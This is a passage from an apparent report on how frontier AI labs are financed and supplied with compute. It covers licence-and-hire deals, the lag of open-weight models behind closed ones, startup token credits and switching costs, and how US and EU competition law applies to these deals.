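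A backer that also supplied the machines might have given Stability more time. Broadcom's notes, for example, let Anthropic postpone its rent. But a lab that spends several times what it earns may still fail later, with larger debts.

Big technology companies largely absorbed three other labs of that period. Two were Inflection AI and Character.AI, through the deals with Microsoft and Google mentioned earlier. The third was Adept, which was building software agents for office work and whose leaders Amazon hired in 2024. In each case the large company also paid to license the startup's technology, reportedly about $650 million for Inflection, $330 million for Adept and $2.7 billion for Character.AI.

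Lack of a backer does not explain all three cases. Microsoft and Nvidia had invested in both Inflection and Adept. Character.AI had no such investor, but its founders had worked at Google and it rented Google's machines.

### How a licence-and-hire deal works

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company pays a startup for the right to use its models and offers jobs to the people who built them, instead of buying the startup's shares as in an ordinary takeover. The startup uses some of the payment to compensate its investors, then carries on with fewer researchers, usually in a less expensive line of business.

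Customers lose a competitor if the startup would otherwise have kept developing models, but they lose much less if it was about to run out of money. Outsiders can rarely tell which is true, because a startup short of money has good reason to hide it while it negotiates.

Licence-and-hire deals may also encourage people to start labs. Suppose a new lab has a 10% chance of becoming worth $7 billion and a 40% chance of a $1 billion deal, and is otherwise worthless. Its expected value to investors is $1.1 billion, or $700 million without the chance of a deal. If the founders need a $1 billion valuation, they can raise the money only because a large company might later absorb the lab.

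The practice has spread to Nvidia. In August 2026 *Startup Funding Watch* (2026), from the small technology blog The CODEW, described a $6 billion deal between Nvidia and the coding-model developer Poolside that combined a licence, hiring and an investment. The blog counts it as Nvidia's third deal of this kind.

### Who pays for the newer labs

**Mistral** raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, including €1.3 billion from ASML, a Dutch company that makes chip-manufacturing machines. ASML does not sell computing power or AI chips, so it is not a backer in the sense used here. But Nvidia is also a shareholder, and Microsoft invested €15 million in 2024. A lab can therefore raise a large sum mainly from outside the usual backers, although €1.7 billion would cover about a month of Anthropic's recent computing costs at the exchange rates of the time.

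Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had no product and no revenue in July 2026, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). That month Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion, according to Reuters, as cited in Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026). The lab expects to have ten times as much computing power within a year. It had raised about $7 billion in all by August, and its other investors include Google's parent, Alphabet, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Most of the money therefore came from Nvidia.

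Nvidia said it invested after "obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research", and the two companies will work together on Nvidia's future chips. The deal also brought Nvidia a customer that had been using a rival chip, Google's TPU, under an earlier agreement.

**Thinking Machines Lab**, the company of former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in its first funding round in July 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and Nvidia and AMD took part, according to 孙 (2026), in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿*. In November 2026 the lab was still negotiating a further $5 billion. Nvidia would provide about half of it, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*. That report dates from September and is based on what Andreessen Horowitz told its investors, so the terms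 may have changed.

Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced in March that it also plans to use at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt costs $38 billion, more than five times the $7 billion that the lab's first round and the proposed one would raise together. Someone else will have to finance most of the buildings and chips. The lab already rents Nvidia chips through Google, in a deal that one source valued in the "single-digit billions", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud inks AI infrastructure deal with Thinking Machines* (2026).

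Reflection AI was worth $25 billion in October 2026, according to *$25 Billion Reflection AI, Backed By Nvidia* (Prior, 2026). It unveiled its first open-weight model, Beam, that month. Nvidia has invested $800 million in the company, according to *英伟达重金力捧！“美版DeepSeek”即将发布开源模型* (董). Reflection has agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for Nvidia chips, after an initial period at a lower rate. Nvidia's entire investment would cover a little over five months at the full rate. Reflection also has a second contract, worth more than $1 billion, with the specialist cloud Nebius.

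Either side can end the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice after the first three months. This protects Reflection from a long minimum commitment if its sales disappoint. But SpaceX owns a competing lab and could take the machines back with the same notice. Reflection would then have three months to replace capacity worth $1.8 billion a year during a shortage, and might have to stop a training run.

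Moonshot, the Chinese lab behind the Kimi models, has a large backer, though it looks like an outsider to people in the United States. In 2024, the Chinese cloud and shopping company Alibaba disclosed that it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of Moonshot. Part of that investment was reportedly in cloud credits. Alibaba's stake has probably shrunk as others invested, but it began larger than the share Amazon or Google holds in Anthropic. Alibaba also develops the competing Qwen models.

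The table gives the latest position for which there is a reliable date, and "investors that sell compute" includes chip makers.

| Lab | Money | Main compute | Investors that sell compute | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability AI | $101m in 2022, later a rescue | Amazon | Intel, from 2023 | Smaller media-tools company (2025) |
| Inflection | About $1.5bn by 2023 | CoreWeave and Microsoft | Microsoft, Nvidia | Leaders went to Microsoft (March 2024) |
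| Adept | About $415m by 2023 | Oracle | Microsoft, Nvidia | Leaders went to Amazon (June 2024) |
| Character.AI | $150m round in 2023 | Google | None before the deal | Founders went to Google (August 2024) |
| Mistral | €1.7bn round in 2025 | Rented and its own | Nvidia, Microsoft | Independent, valued at €11.7bn (September 2025) |
| Safe Superintelligence | About $7bn by August 2026 | Google, then Nvidia systems | Nvidia, Alphabet | No product or revenue (July 2026) |
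| Thinking Machines | $2bn in 2025, $5bn under discussion | Google, with Nvidia systems planned | Nvidia, AMD | Second generation of models (November 2026) |
| Reflection AI | $800m from Nvidia, plus other investors | SpaceX and Nebius | Nvidia | First model unveiled (October 2026) |
| Moonshot | About $800m from Alibaba, plus other investors | Not fully disclosed | Alibaba | Best open-weight model (December 2026) |

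A company can start on venture capital alone. In December 2026 the former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean raised $1.2 billion for a new company, Discovery Loop, in a round led by the venture firm Radical Ventures, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. At October's rental price, that would rent about 50,000 H100 chips for a year, a twelfth of what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025.

Some venture firms also supply GPUs. *AI Investors Hoard GPU Power* describes a plan by Andreessen Horowitz to acquire more than 20,000 of them and offer them cheaply or free to the startups it funds. This gives a young lab a source of compute that doesn't sell a competing model. But 20,000 GPUs shared among many companies suit research and small models, and a lab that succeeds will soon need a much larger supplier.

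### How far behind are open-weight models?

A lab that publishes its model's weights can attract users without a sales force or large data centres, because other companies can run the model for them. If outsiders have an easy way into the market, it may therefore be through releasing open-weight models.

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed ones, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Raschka (2026). Raschka took each open model's score on an index that combines many tests and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. By 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 368.

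Other measures give longer gaps.

| Measure | Open-weight models compared | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress index, 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| Progress index, 3 December | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days | Raschka |
| Epoch AI's general capabilities index, September | Average gap | About 4 months | Mozilla |
| Length of task a model can finish, September | Fitted trend | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
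| Hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The September figures come from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and the last figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla promotes open software, so it has an interest in reporting a small gap, but it estimates a longer gap than Raschka does.

The gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the date of the comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by one day each day. It will shrink only when a better open model appears. Comparing models on their release dates therefore makes the open ones look their best. Raschka points out that closed labs may also have reached the same scores months earlier with models they had not yet released.

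The gap at release rose from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 to 130 for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, then fell to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Task length better shows what a lead of a few months means to a customer. The evaluation group METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. On Mozilla's trend, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks 2^(4.4 / 5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. If the best closed model could finish a 12-hour task, the best open one could finish a task of about seven hours, and a customer with a one-hour job would hardly notice the difference.

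Open models are now good enough for a lot of paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. They think nobody used R1, an earlier open model, for economically valuable work. Fireworks, which runs models for other firms, was processing 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March.

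Usage is a poor guide to revenue, though. Open models sometimes get most of the use on services that offer many models side by side, but a much smaller share of business spending, as 董 reports. Labs that arrive late also have to charge less. At the rate of price decline Roodman and Bye estimated for the first quarter after a new level of performance appears, a lab that arrives 93 days late can charge about a third of what the first seller charged.

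### A different backer

The open-weight models are evidence that labs can still enter, but most of these labs have a different backer. Alibaba has a large stake in Moonshot, and Nvidia has invested in Thinking Machines and Reflection. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, comes from Amazon, which is one of the largest backers.

DeepSeek is a stronger counterexample. A hedge fund run by its founder paid for the work that led to R1, and no cloud provider owned DeepSeek. It still had a rich parent, but the fund did not sell computing power to other labs. DeepSeek also shows that an entrant can be important without becoming large, since its published methods were useful to others.

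Even limited competition between backers helps. Nvidia wants more customers for its chips, and it doesn't sell a rival to ChatGPT or Claude on the scale that Google does. A lab funded by Nvidia can therefore compete with one funded by Amazon. But Nvidia has invested in most of the newer American labs and also in OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies they are trying to catch.

Ergo also makes it harder for smaller open-weight labs to compete. Amazon can give a model away and earn money when customers run it on Amazon's machines. Thinking Machines' latest model scored 31 on one index in early November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46. 孙 reported that the Thinking Machines model was about to become the best open-weight model from outside China. Within weeks, Ergo was ahead of every other American open-weight model on a different index, the one Raschka uses. A lab that hopes to earn money by helping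 businesses adapt an open model now has to compete with a free model from a company that also supplies the computing.

### Free credits for startups that rent models

A startup that builds a product such as a legal assistant on Claude or GPT doesn't need to train a frontier model. It pays by the token, the fragment of a word that labs use as a unit of sale. The largest suppliers are often generous to these companies.

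Cloud providers have offered credits for years. By 2024, Amazon had given startups more than $6 billion in credits over the previous decade, according to Sumability's *Amazon Offers Free AI Credits to Startups*, a summary of a 2024 report. In spring 2024, Amazon also began letting startups spend their credits on models from Meta, Mistral, Cohere and others, Shibu reported in Entrepreneur. This helped the smaller labs a little, since a startup with Amazon credits could try Mistral's models for free.

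OpenAI and Anthropic joined in on a large scale in 2026. Both concentrated on Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley programme that invests in very young companies. In May OpenAI offered each Y Combinator startup $2 million of tokens in exchange for shares. Anthropic raised its grant from $30,000 to $500,000 without asking for shares. OpenAI then changed its offer to $500,000 free, with another $1.5 million available for shares, according to 凤凰网科技's *美AI巨头为抢客户大打价格战* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

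No single company was reported to give a startup $3 million, although the widely circulated figure from that report is easy to misread that way. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic are giving away millions in computing power* explains that some founders had competing offers that added up to more than $3 million. Google offers up to $500,000, so a startup that accepted everything from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI would reach exactly $3 million, but it would have to give OpenAI shares for half of it.

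The second figure is $800 million a year for Y Combinator startups. It is a ceiling for OpenAI and Anthropic combined:

4 groups a year × 200 startups × ($500,000 + $500,000) = $800 million

The total is based on every startup accepting both grants. It leaves out OpenAI's offer of tokens for shares, which could add $1.2 billion if every startup took it. It also counts tokens at their list price. If startups used 60% of their credits, and each dollar of tokens cost the labs 40 cents to produce, the free grants would cost $192 million.

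Anthropic's half of the ceiling, $400 million, is a little over two days of its third-quarter revenue. A smaller lab would find the offer hard to match. At a cost of 40 cents per dollar of tokens, giving all 800 startups $500,000 each would cost the lab $160 million, a fifth of what Nvidia put into Reflection. The labs' suppliers partly pay for these credits by providing capital that helps the labs spend more than they earn.

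Credits help the startups that get them. Some founders said they could wait longer before raising money. Touchmark, which Y Combinator accepted in May, received $1 million of tokens from the two labs before the programme had started. But most young companies are not in Y Combinator. Anthropic's general offer in October 2026 was a free year of its Team plan and $1,000 of credits (Hale, 2026, *Anthropic is offering startups a free year of Claude Team*). Two startups with the same product can therefore have very different costs, depending on whether an accelerator accepted them.

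Credits also make it harder to sell a cheap model. Christopher Acker, whose company SuperPenguin tracks firms' spending on AI, said he would choose an expensive Anthropic model with free credits over a cheap Chinese one that he had to pay for.

A coding startup that competes with a lab's own products and pays developer prices for tokens also can't match what the lab's subscriptions offer the heaviest users. A heavy user of Anthropic's $200-a-month plan could consume tokens worth $8,000 at developer prices, and a heavy user of OpenAI's equivalent plan could consume $14,000 worth, according to SemiAnalysis research cited by 凤凰网科技. These figures are maximums, and most of the gap could disappear with lighter use. If the average subscriber used 2.5% of Anthropic's limit, the $200 fee would cover the tokens in full, even at developer prices.

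### When the credits run out

Suppose a startup has $500,000 of credits from one lab and uses $50,000 of tokens a month. The credits run out after ten months, and its bill rises from zero to $50,000 a month. That is $600,000 a year, or a fifth of a $3 million first funding round.

To move to another lab's model, the startup has to rewrite its instructions to the model, test the results and fix whatever goes wrong. If that takes two engineers two months at $20,000 a month each, and running both models during the changeover costs another $20,000, the move costs $100,000. For two equally good models, the rival must offer a discount of at least

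Discount = cost of moving / (monthly bill × months the startup plans ahead)

Over 12 months that is $100,000 / $600,000, or about 17%.

| Situation | Discount from list price the rival must offer |
|---|---|
| $50,000 a month, planning 12 months ahead | 17% |
| The same, but the startup has cash for only six months | 33% |
| $500,000 a month, same cost of moving | 1.7% |
| $50,000 a month, but the first lab cuts its price by 20% to keep the customer | 37% |

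A small startup short of cash is therefore the hardest to win over, even though it has the most to gain from a lower bill. A startup that has grown tenfold will switch for a small discount, unless its product has become so complicated that switching also costs much more.

A rival can also cover a company's cost of switching. In May 2026, OpenAI offered two free months of Codex, its coding tool, to companies that wanted to switch, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI and Anthropic are locked in a freebie war* (2026). Less than an hour later, Anthropic raised the usage limits on its own coding tool by 50%. In the example, two free months are worth $100,000, the same as the cost of moving.

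An open-weight model could be cheaper still. In September, Mozilla found one that scored two points below Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price. At that price, the startup's monthly bill would fall from $50,000 to $15,000, and it would recover the cost of switching in about three months. If the open model needed 50% more tokens for the same work, recovering the cost would take nearly four months.

While the credits last, the startup has no reason to do any of this. Its current model is free, so it would lose money by moving to a rival at 30% of the price, or even 1%. The credits protect the lab from cheaper competitors for ten months, during which the startup builds its product around the lab's model. The lab is less protected if the startup also has credits from a second lab. The startup can then use up one lab's credits before moving to the other's, and by the time both run out, its product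 works with either model.

Larger customers can face a similar price jump. *Anthropic's Hard Cap vs OpenAI's Soft Touch* (Parekh, 2026) cites a report in The Information in which managers at three software companies said that Anthropic ends a business customer's discount once the customer reaches its contract's usage limit. With a 20% discount, additional tokens with a list price of $1 million would cost $800,000 below the limit and $1 million above it.

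Leaving a cloud provider usually costs more than changing models, because the startup also has to move its data, databases and security settings. Rules on switching charges can lower part of this cost, but the startup still has to pay engineers to do the work.

### Survivors and the missing comparison group

The labs in the table are a poor sample. They became well known because they raised a lot of money, built something people noticed or ended in a large deal. The table omits teams that asked for computing power, heard the price and took jobs at Google instead.

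The founders are also unusual. Murati and Sutskever had senior jobs at OpenAI, Dean was Google's chief scientist, and Reflection's chief executive also came from Google. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, has started a London lab called Ineffable Intelligence. It gets its Nvidia chips from Google Cloud, according to *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026). These founders' success in raising money is weak evidence that an equally able researcher unknown to investors could do the same.

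Comparing labs that have a backer with labs that don't can mislead, even if the list of labs is complete. Suppose 100 teams start labs, 20 of them strong and 80 weak. Half of the strong teams survive and a tenth of the weak ones do, with or without a backer. Backers can judge quality a little, and they choose 10 strong teams and 10 weak ones. Then 30% of the backed labs survive, compared with 15% of the others, even though backing had no effect on survival.

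| | Strong | Weak | Survivors | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a backer | 10 | 10 | 6 | 30% |
| Without one | 10 | 70 | 12 | 15% |

Labs with a backer survive twice as often, yet the backers' money has made no difference at all. They simply chose better teams.

A second problem is that a lab may gain a backer only after it has done well. Nvidia invests in so many promising labs that it is likely to offer to invest in any that succeed without a backer, and by the time such a lab is famous, it counts as having one. The near absence of successful labs without a backer may therefore partly reflect how readily Nvidia invests rather than how much labs need a backer.

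The evidence lacks a comparison group of labs that had equally good teams, plans and timing but that no backer chose. The failures of 2024 don't provide one, because Inflection and Adept had backers, and Stability had management troubles as well as unpaid bills.

### What would show deterred entry

Evidence of deterred entry has to come from companies that never started or that stopped early. Venture firms have some of this evidence in their notes on rejected proposals, which often include a reason. An investigator could count how many notes mention the cost of computing, a competitor with a large backer, or a weak team. Notes written before anyone had asked about competition would be more convincing.

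Researchers could also compare language-model startups with startups in fields such as weather forecasting or materials design, which can need a lot of computing without competing directly with OpenAI or Anthropic. Suppose that after a large funding deal the number of new language-model startups fell from 40 a year to 24, while the number in other compute-heavy fields fell from 50 to 40. A general shortage of chips could explain a 20% fall, but that would have left 32 language-model startups, eight more than there were. The deal may have scared off the founders of those eight, or they may have concluded that the market was already full.

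Job records would help show whether lack of compute or competition for talent keeps researchers from starting companies. A researcher who leaves a leading lab generally chooses between starting a company, joining a small one and joining another giant. If fewer people started companies after each large deal, and those who had planned to do so said they could not get compute, that would support the critics. If they cited better salary offers instead, that would suggest competition for talent was the main cause.

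The jump in credits in May 2026 created a natural experiment for startups that rent models. Y Combinator companies that started just before it had access to far fewer free tokens than those that started just after, but were otherwise similar. Researchers could follow both groups, along with startups from another accelerator whose credits did not change. They would need to know how many companies survived, when each one's credits ran out, and whether it then paid full price, switched to another provider or closed. If most stayed and paid full price even though an equally good model cost a third as much, the credits had probably locked them in.

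## Can competition law reach these deals?

Competition law can reach these deals, but usually because of their conditions rather than the subsidy itself. Courts in the United States and Europe welcome low prices unless something else is wrong. No court or authority is known to have found that an AI funding partnership broke competition law. The newest official inquiries, in late 2026, concern Nvidia's acquisitions and sales methods more than the cloud companies' stakes in labs.

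### Harm to a competitor and harm to competition

A lab that closes because its competitor got cheap computing power may have no legal claim. In the United States, a private claimant must show "antitrust injury", meaning harm caused by a loss of competition and not just by a competitor doing better.

The Supreme Court set this rule in 1977, in a case about bowling alleys that resembles the AI deals. Brunswick, which made bowling equipment, had taken over alleys that could not pay for the machines it sold them. Other alleys sued, saying they would have won the failing alleys' customers if Brunswick's money had not kept those alleys open. They lost because they were complaining about having more competition. A small lab that sued Amazon for keeping Anthropic going through its early losses would face the same objection.

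A federal judge made a similar distinction in recent AI cases, dismissing suits against Google by the education company Chegg and the publisher Penske Media (PYMNTS, *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search*, 2026). The judge ruled that Google's AI search features may reduce traffic to websites but do not violate antitrust law (MobileSyrup, *Judge dismisses antitrust lawsuits over Google AI Overviews*, 2026).

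A lab has a stronger case if its customers are harmed too. For example, a supplier might withhold machines from a lab, causing it to close and allowing the remaining labs to raise their prices by 10%. The supplier's conduct would then have harmed both the lab and its customers. Evidence about prices, quality and choice therefore counts for more in court than a list of failed startups.

### Merger law and minority stakes

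Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger law, prohibits a company from buying "any part" of another company's shares if the effect may be to substantially lessen competition. The government does not have to prove that the buyer controls the other company or has a monopoly, or that the purchase has already caused harm. The law exempts shares bought solely as an investment, as long as the owner does not use them to reduce competition.

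The best precedent for critics of the AI deals is a 1957 Supreme Court ruling against du Pont, a chemical company that owned 23% of General Motors and supplied about two-thirds of its paint. The Court held that the shareholding was illegal because it helped du Pont win those orders at other suppliers' expense. Du Pont had bought the shares between 1917 and 1919, and the government did not sue until 1949, so a backer can't assume that an old investment is safe.

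Amazon likewise has a stake in a large customer, owning 14.6% of Anthropic. But its shares carry no votes, and Anthropic also buys computing power from Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. A rival cloud company would have to show that Amazon won Anthropic's business because of its shares rather than its prices or chips. A lab without a backer would have to show that Amazon treats it worse because of the stake, and there is no public evidence of that.

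Google's stake raises a second concern, because Google and Anthropic sell competing models. US authorities measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. Under their 2023 guidelines, they presume a merger is harmful if it raises this sum by more than 100 points, to above 1,800.

In the Menlo Ventures estimate mentioned earlier, Google had 21% of the revenue from selling model access to developers, and Anthropic and OpenAI together had 67%. If Anthropic had 40% and OpenAI 27%, these three companies alone would put the index at 2,770. A full merger of Google and Anthropic would add 2 × 21 × 40, or 1,680 points. For a stake that brings a share of the profits but no influence, economists use

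Increase = size of stake × Google's share × Anthropic's share

which gives 0.134 × 21 × 40, or about 113 points. That is just over the line, but the authorities drew the line for full mergers, and the increase would drop below 100 if Anthropic's market share were 35%. It is enough to justify asking questions, but probably not enough to win a case.

Competition authorities may also learn of these deals late. Companies must usually notify them before buying a large number of voting shares, but generally not before buying non-voting shares.

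European Union merger rules reach fewer of these deals because they generally apply only when a buyer gains lasting control. In 2024 the European Commission concluded that Microsoft had not gained such control of OpenAI. The UK's test of "material influence" is easier to meet, but none of the CMA's three partnership cases reached a full review.

### Why Google kept its Anthropic shares

The proposal to make Google sell its Anthropic stake came from the search monopoly case, not a merger case. The Justice Department withdrew it in March 2025 because it risked unintended consequences. Judge Mehta's remedies decision that September did not require a sale, and Google has since invested billions more in Anthropic.

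The proposal also had a legal weakness. Mehta had found that Google illegally protected its search monopoly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default, but he had made no such finding about its purchase of shares in Anthropic. Courts expect a remedy to fit the violation, so the department would have had to show that the stake could help Google keep or rebuild its search monopoly. The department could argue this because people now ask chatbots many questions instead of using a search engine, but the argument depends on a forecast of how chatbots will affect competition in search.

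The judge did extend the remedy to AI by barring Google from exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app. Such deals closely resemble the search deals he had ruled illegal.

### Nvidia, Hugging Face and Run:ai

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the main site where developers share open AI models, for $12.9 billion. By late October the Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. The department had not announced a decision by early December.

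The deal matters for labs without a large backer, because many of them rely on open models to reach customers. If Nvidia made models on the site easier to run on its own chips than on Google's or AMD's, buyers would have another reason to choose Nvidia. Nvidia's data-centre revenue is running at about $430 billion a year, so if favouring its own chips raised that by 1%, the extra sales would match the purchase price in three years.

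Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and to keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds. It also has a commercial reason to do so, since developers can post their models elsewhere. The government would have to show that enough developers would stay even if the site got worse for users of rival chips.

*Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) reports that the inquiry runs alongside a broader, years-long investigation of Nvidia. The broader investigation began under President Biden and covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its shares in other companies and its sales methods. Officials have also reportedly examined whether Nvidia structured its $20 billion deal with the chip startup Groq to avoid a merger review, by licensing Groq's technology and hiring its leaders instead of buying the company. If courts let such structures escape review, the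 licence-and-hire deals with AI labs would also be hard to challenge as mergers.

Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software gets more work out of AI chips. Run:ai was too small for the deal to face an automatic EU review, but Italy used a special power to call it in and passed it to the European Commission, which approved it without conditions in December 2024. Nvidia still went to court, arguing that the Commission had no right to review the deal.

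The EU's General Court is due to rule on 16 December 2026. In an earlier case, the EU's highest court stopped the Commission from reviewing deals referred by countries that couldn't review them under their own law. Italy had a discretionary power to review the Run:ai deal, so the dispute is about whether such a power is enough. A win for Nvidia would not change the outcome for Run:ai, since that deal has already gone through, but it would make it harder for the Commission to review large companies' purchases of small AI startups in future.

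### Shared directors

Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies above a certain size. A claimant doesn't have to prove that the arrangement did any harm. The usual remedy is for the person to leave one of the boards.

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI until March 2023. The overlap would be harder to defend today because the two companies now compete more directly. US authorities argued in January 2025 that companies cannot use board observers to get around Section 8, but by then Microsoft had given up its observer position at OpenAI.

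The law also makes an exception when the sales on which the two companies compete are less than 2% of either company's total sales. This can help very large companies. Microsoft's revenue is running at roughly $370 billion a year, so it could have more than $7 billion of competing sales and still qualify.

Section 8 does not apply to a backer that learns a lab's plans through a contract instead of a board seat. Most of the backers' influence comes from contracts, so Section 8 is now of little use to critics of these deals.

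### Exclusive dealing

An exclusive contract is illegal in the United States if it closes off a substantial part of the market to rivals and the harm outweighs the benefits. Courts look at the share of the market affected, how long the contract lasts and how easily the customer can leave. In a 2001 case against Microsoft, an appeals court said claimants usually must show that the contracts close off roughly 40% or 50% of the market, though a smaller share can be enough if the defendant is a monopolist.

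A contract's length alone does not make it violate competition law. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld a 20-year contract for a Florida electricity company to buy all the coal for a new plant from one supplier, because the contract covered less than 1% of the relevant coal market.

Anthropic's minimum spending commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year. If customers worldwide spent $300 billion a year on AI cloud services, those three contracts would cover about 11% of the market. They also leave Anthropic free to buy more from any supplier, and they protect suppliers that build data centres for it. A smaller cloud company would have a stronger case arguing that many such contracts together shut it out, but it would need evidence about other large customers too.

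Competition law applies more readily to Microsoft's old contract with OpenAI, because that contract was exclusive. But OpenAI was free to use other suppliers by October 2025, so the dispute today is mainly about compensation.

### The ChatGPT subscribers' lawsuit

Eleven current and former ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft over that contract on 13 October 2025. Their complaint, *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), written by the law firm Bathaee Dunne, alleges that Microsoft kept OpenAI short of computing power while preparing a competing product, Copilot. The plaintiffs say this raised ChatGPT's price or lowered its quality at the same price. They want triple damages for people who subscribed between 30 November 2022 and 1 February 2025, and an order ending the restriction.

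The subscribers argue that Microsoft and OpenAI are competitors and that an agreement between competitors to limit output is automatically illegal. If a court accepted this, the subscribers would not have to prove the contract's wider effect on the market. According to TechRadar's *'A secret agreement'*, Microsoft replied that the contract was about cloud services, that the alleged harm was in the chatbot market, and that OpenAI alone set the subscription price. Courts usually judge a contract between a supplier and its customer by weighing its harms and benefits, even when the two also compete.

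The most striking evidence in the complaint is that OpenAI cut the price of a leading model by 80% on 10 June 2025, when news came out that it would buy computing power from Google. The subscribers call this a natural experiment.

The price cut is a poor experiment, though. It applied to developers who pay by the token, while subscribers kept paying about $20 a month. OpenAI said it had found a more efficient way to run the model, and it was also under pressure from DeepSeek's cheap models. A new supplier could not have cut costs by 80% in a day unless its machines were already running much of OpenAI's workload.

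The complaint also describes two shortages in early 2025. In February, OpenAI restricted GPT-4.5 to customers paying $200 a month, and in March it limited how many images people could make. Sam Altman blamed a lack of GPUs for both. But Microsoft had already loosened its exclusive hold on new capacity in January, which makes the link between the shortages and the contract less direct. This doesn't clear Microsoft, because finding and setting up machines takes months.

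Microsoft's motive is uncertain too, because it received a share of OpenAI's revenue. When OpenAI loses a $20 subscriber, Microsoft would lose $4 if its share is a fifth, plus another $4 if OpenAI would have spent $10 on computing power that Microsoft sells at a 40% margin. If a Copilot subscriber brings Microsoft $10 of profit, limiting OpenAI's computing power is profitable only if more than 80% of the lost subscribers move to Copilot. If Microsoft's data centres are full and it can rent the machines to someone else, the threshold falls to 40%. Both figures seem high for a market with several other chatbots. The subscribers accept that Microsoft gave up long-term profits but argue that it did so to stop OpenAI from overtaking Copilot.

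Microsoft asked the court in December 2025 to dismiss the case or send it to private arbitration, calling the claims devoid of fact and economic sense (Riley, 2025, *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit*). At a hearing in April 2026, it argued that any injury to subscribers was indirect and speculative (Miller, 2026, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*). Judge P. Casey Pitts then refused to send the case to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim (Law360, *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*).

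The ruling narrowed the lawsuit but did not end it. The complaint also included a claim under California's unfair competition law, which forbids some business practices that antitrust law allows. A dismissal at this stage means the allegations, even if true, did not make a valid antitrust claim. It does not establish that Microsoft gave OpenAI all the computing power it could.

### Tying

A company ties two products when it will sell one only to customers who also take the other. In the United States, the claimant must show that the products are separate, that the seller has market power over the first, that it forced customers to take the second, and that this affects a substantial amount of trade. In 1984 the Supreme Court found that a hospital with 30% of local patients did not have enough market power. Google, the largest owner of AI computing power, has about a quarter of the world's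 supply.

Critics could argue that a backer illegally ties its money to the purchase of its cloud services. In the 1960s the property developer Fortner made a similar claim against U.S. Steel, which had lent it money on generous terms provided it bought the company's prefabricated houses. The Supreme Court agreed that a lender could illegally tie a loan to the purchase of another product. But Fortner lost in 1977 because U.S. Steel had no special power in the market for loans. The Court said the loan terms showed only "a willingness to provide cheap financing in order to sell expensive houses".

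Amazon and Google could say much the same about their investments in Anthropic. In 2019, when few investors would risk $1 billion on a lab, a claimant might have argued that Microsoft had real power over OpenAI's funding. It would be very hard to make that argument about Anthropic's investors in late 2026, when the public was also buying its shares.

Nvidia has much more market power. US officials are looking into whether it offered customers larger allocations of its chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to a Reuters report relayed by 鲍 in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. If it did, a customer might buy Nvidia's networking equipment to get scarce chips sooner, even though a competitor's equipment was better.

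Nvidia could answer that chips sit idle without suitable networking equipment, so it makes sense to serve customers with complete systems first. That would be reasonable if Nvidia gave equal priority to customers who had suitable equipment from other suppliers. The claim about allocations comes from unnamed sources, and an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing. The claim also concerns rival equipment makers more than rival labs, although a lab that wants to mix Nvidia's products with others might have to wait longer.

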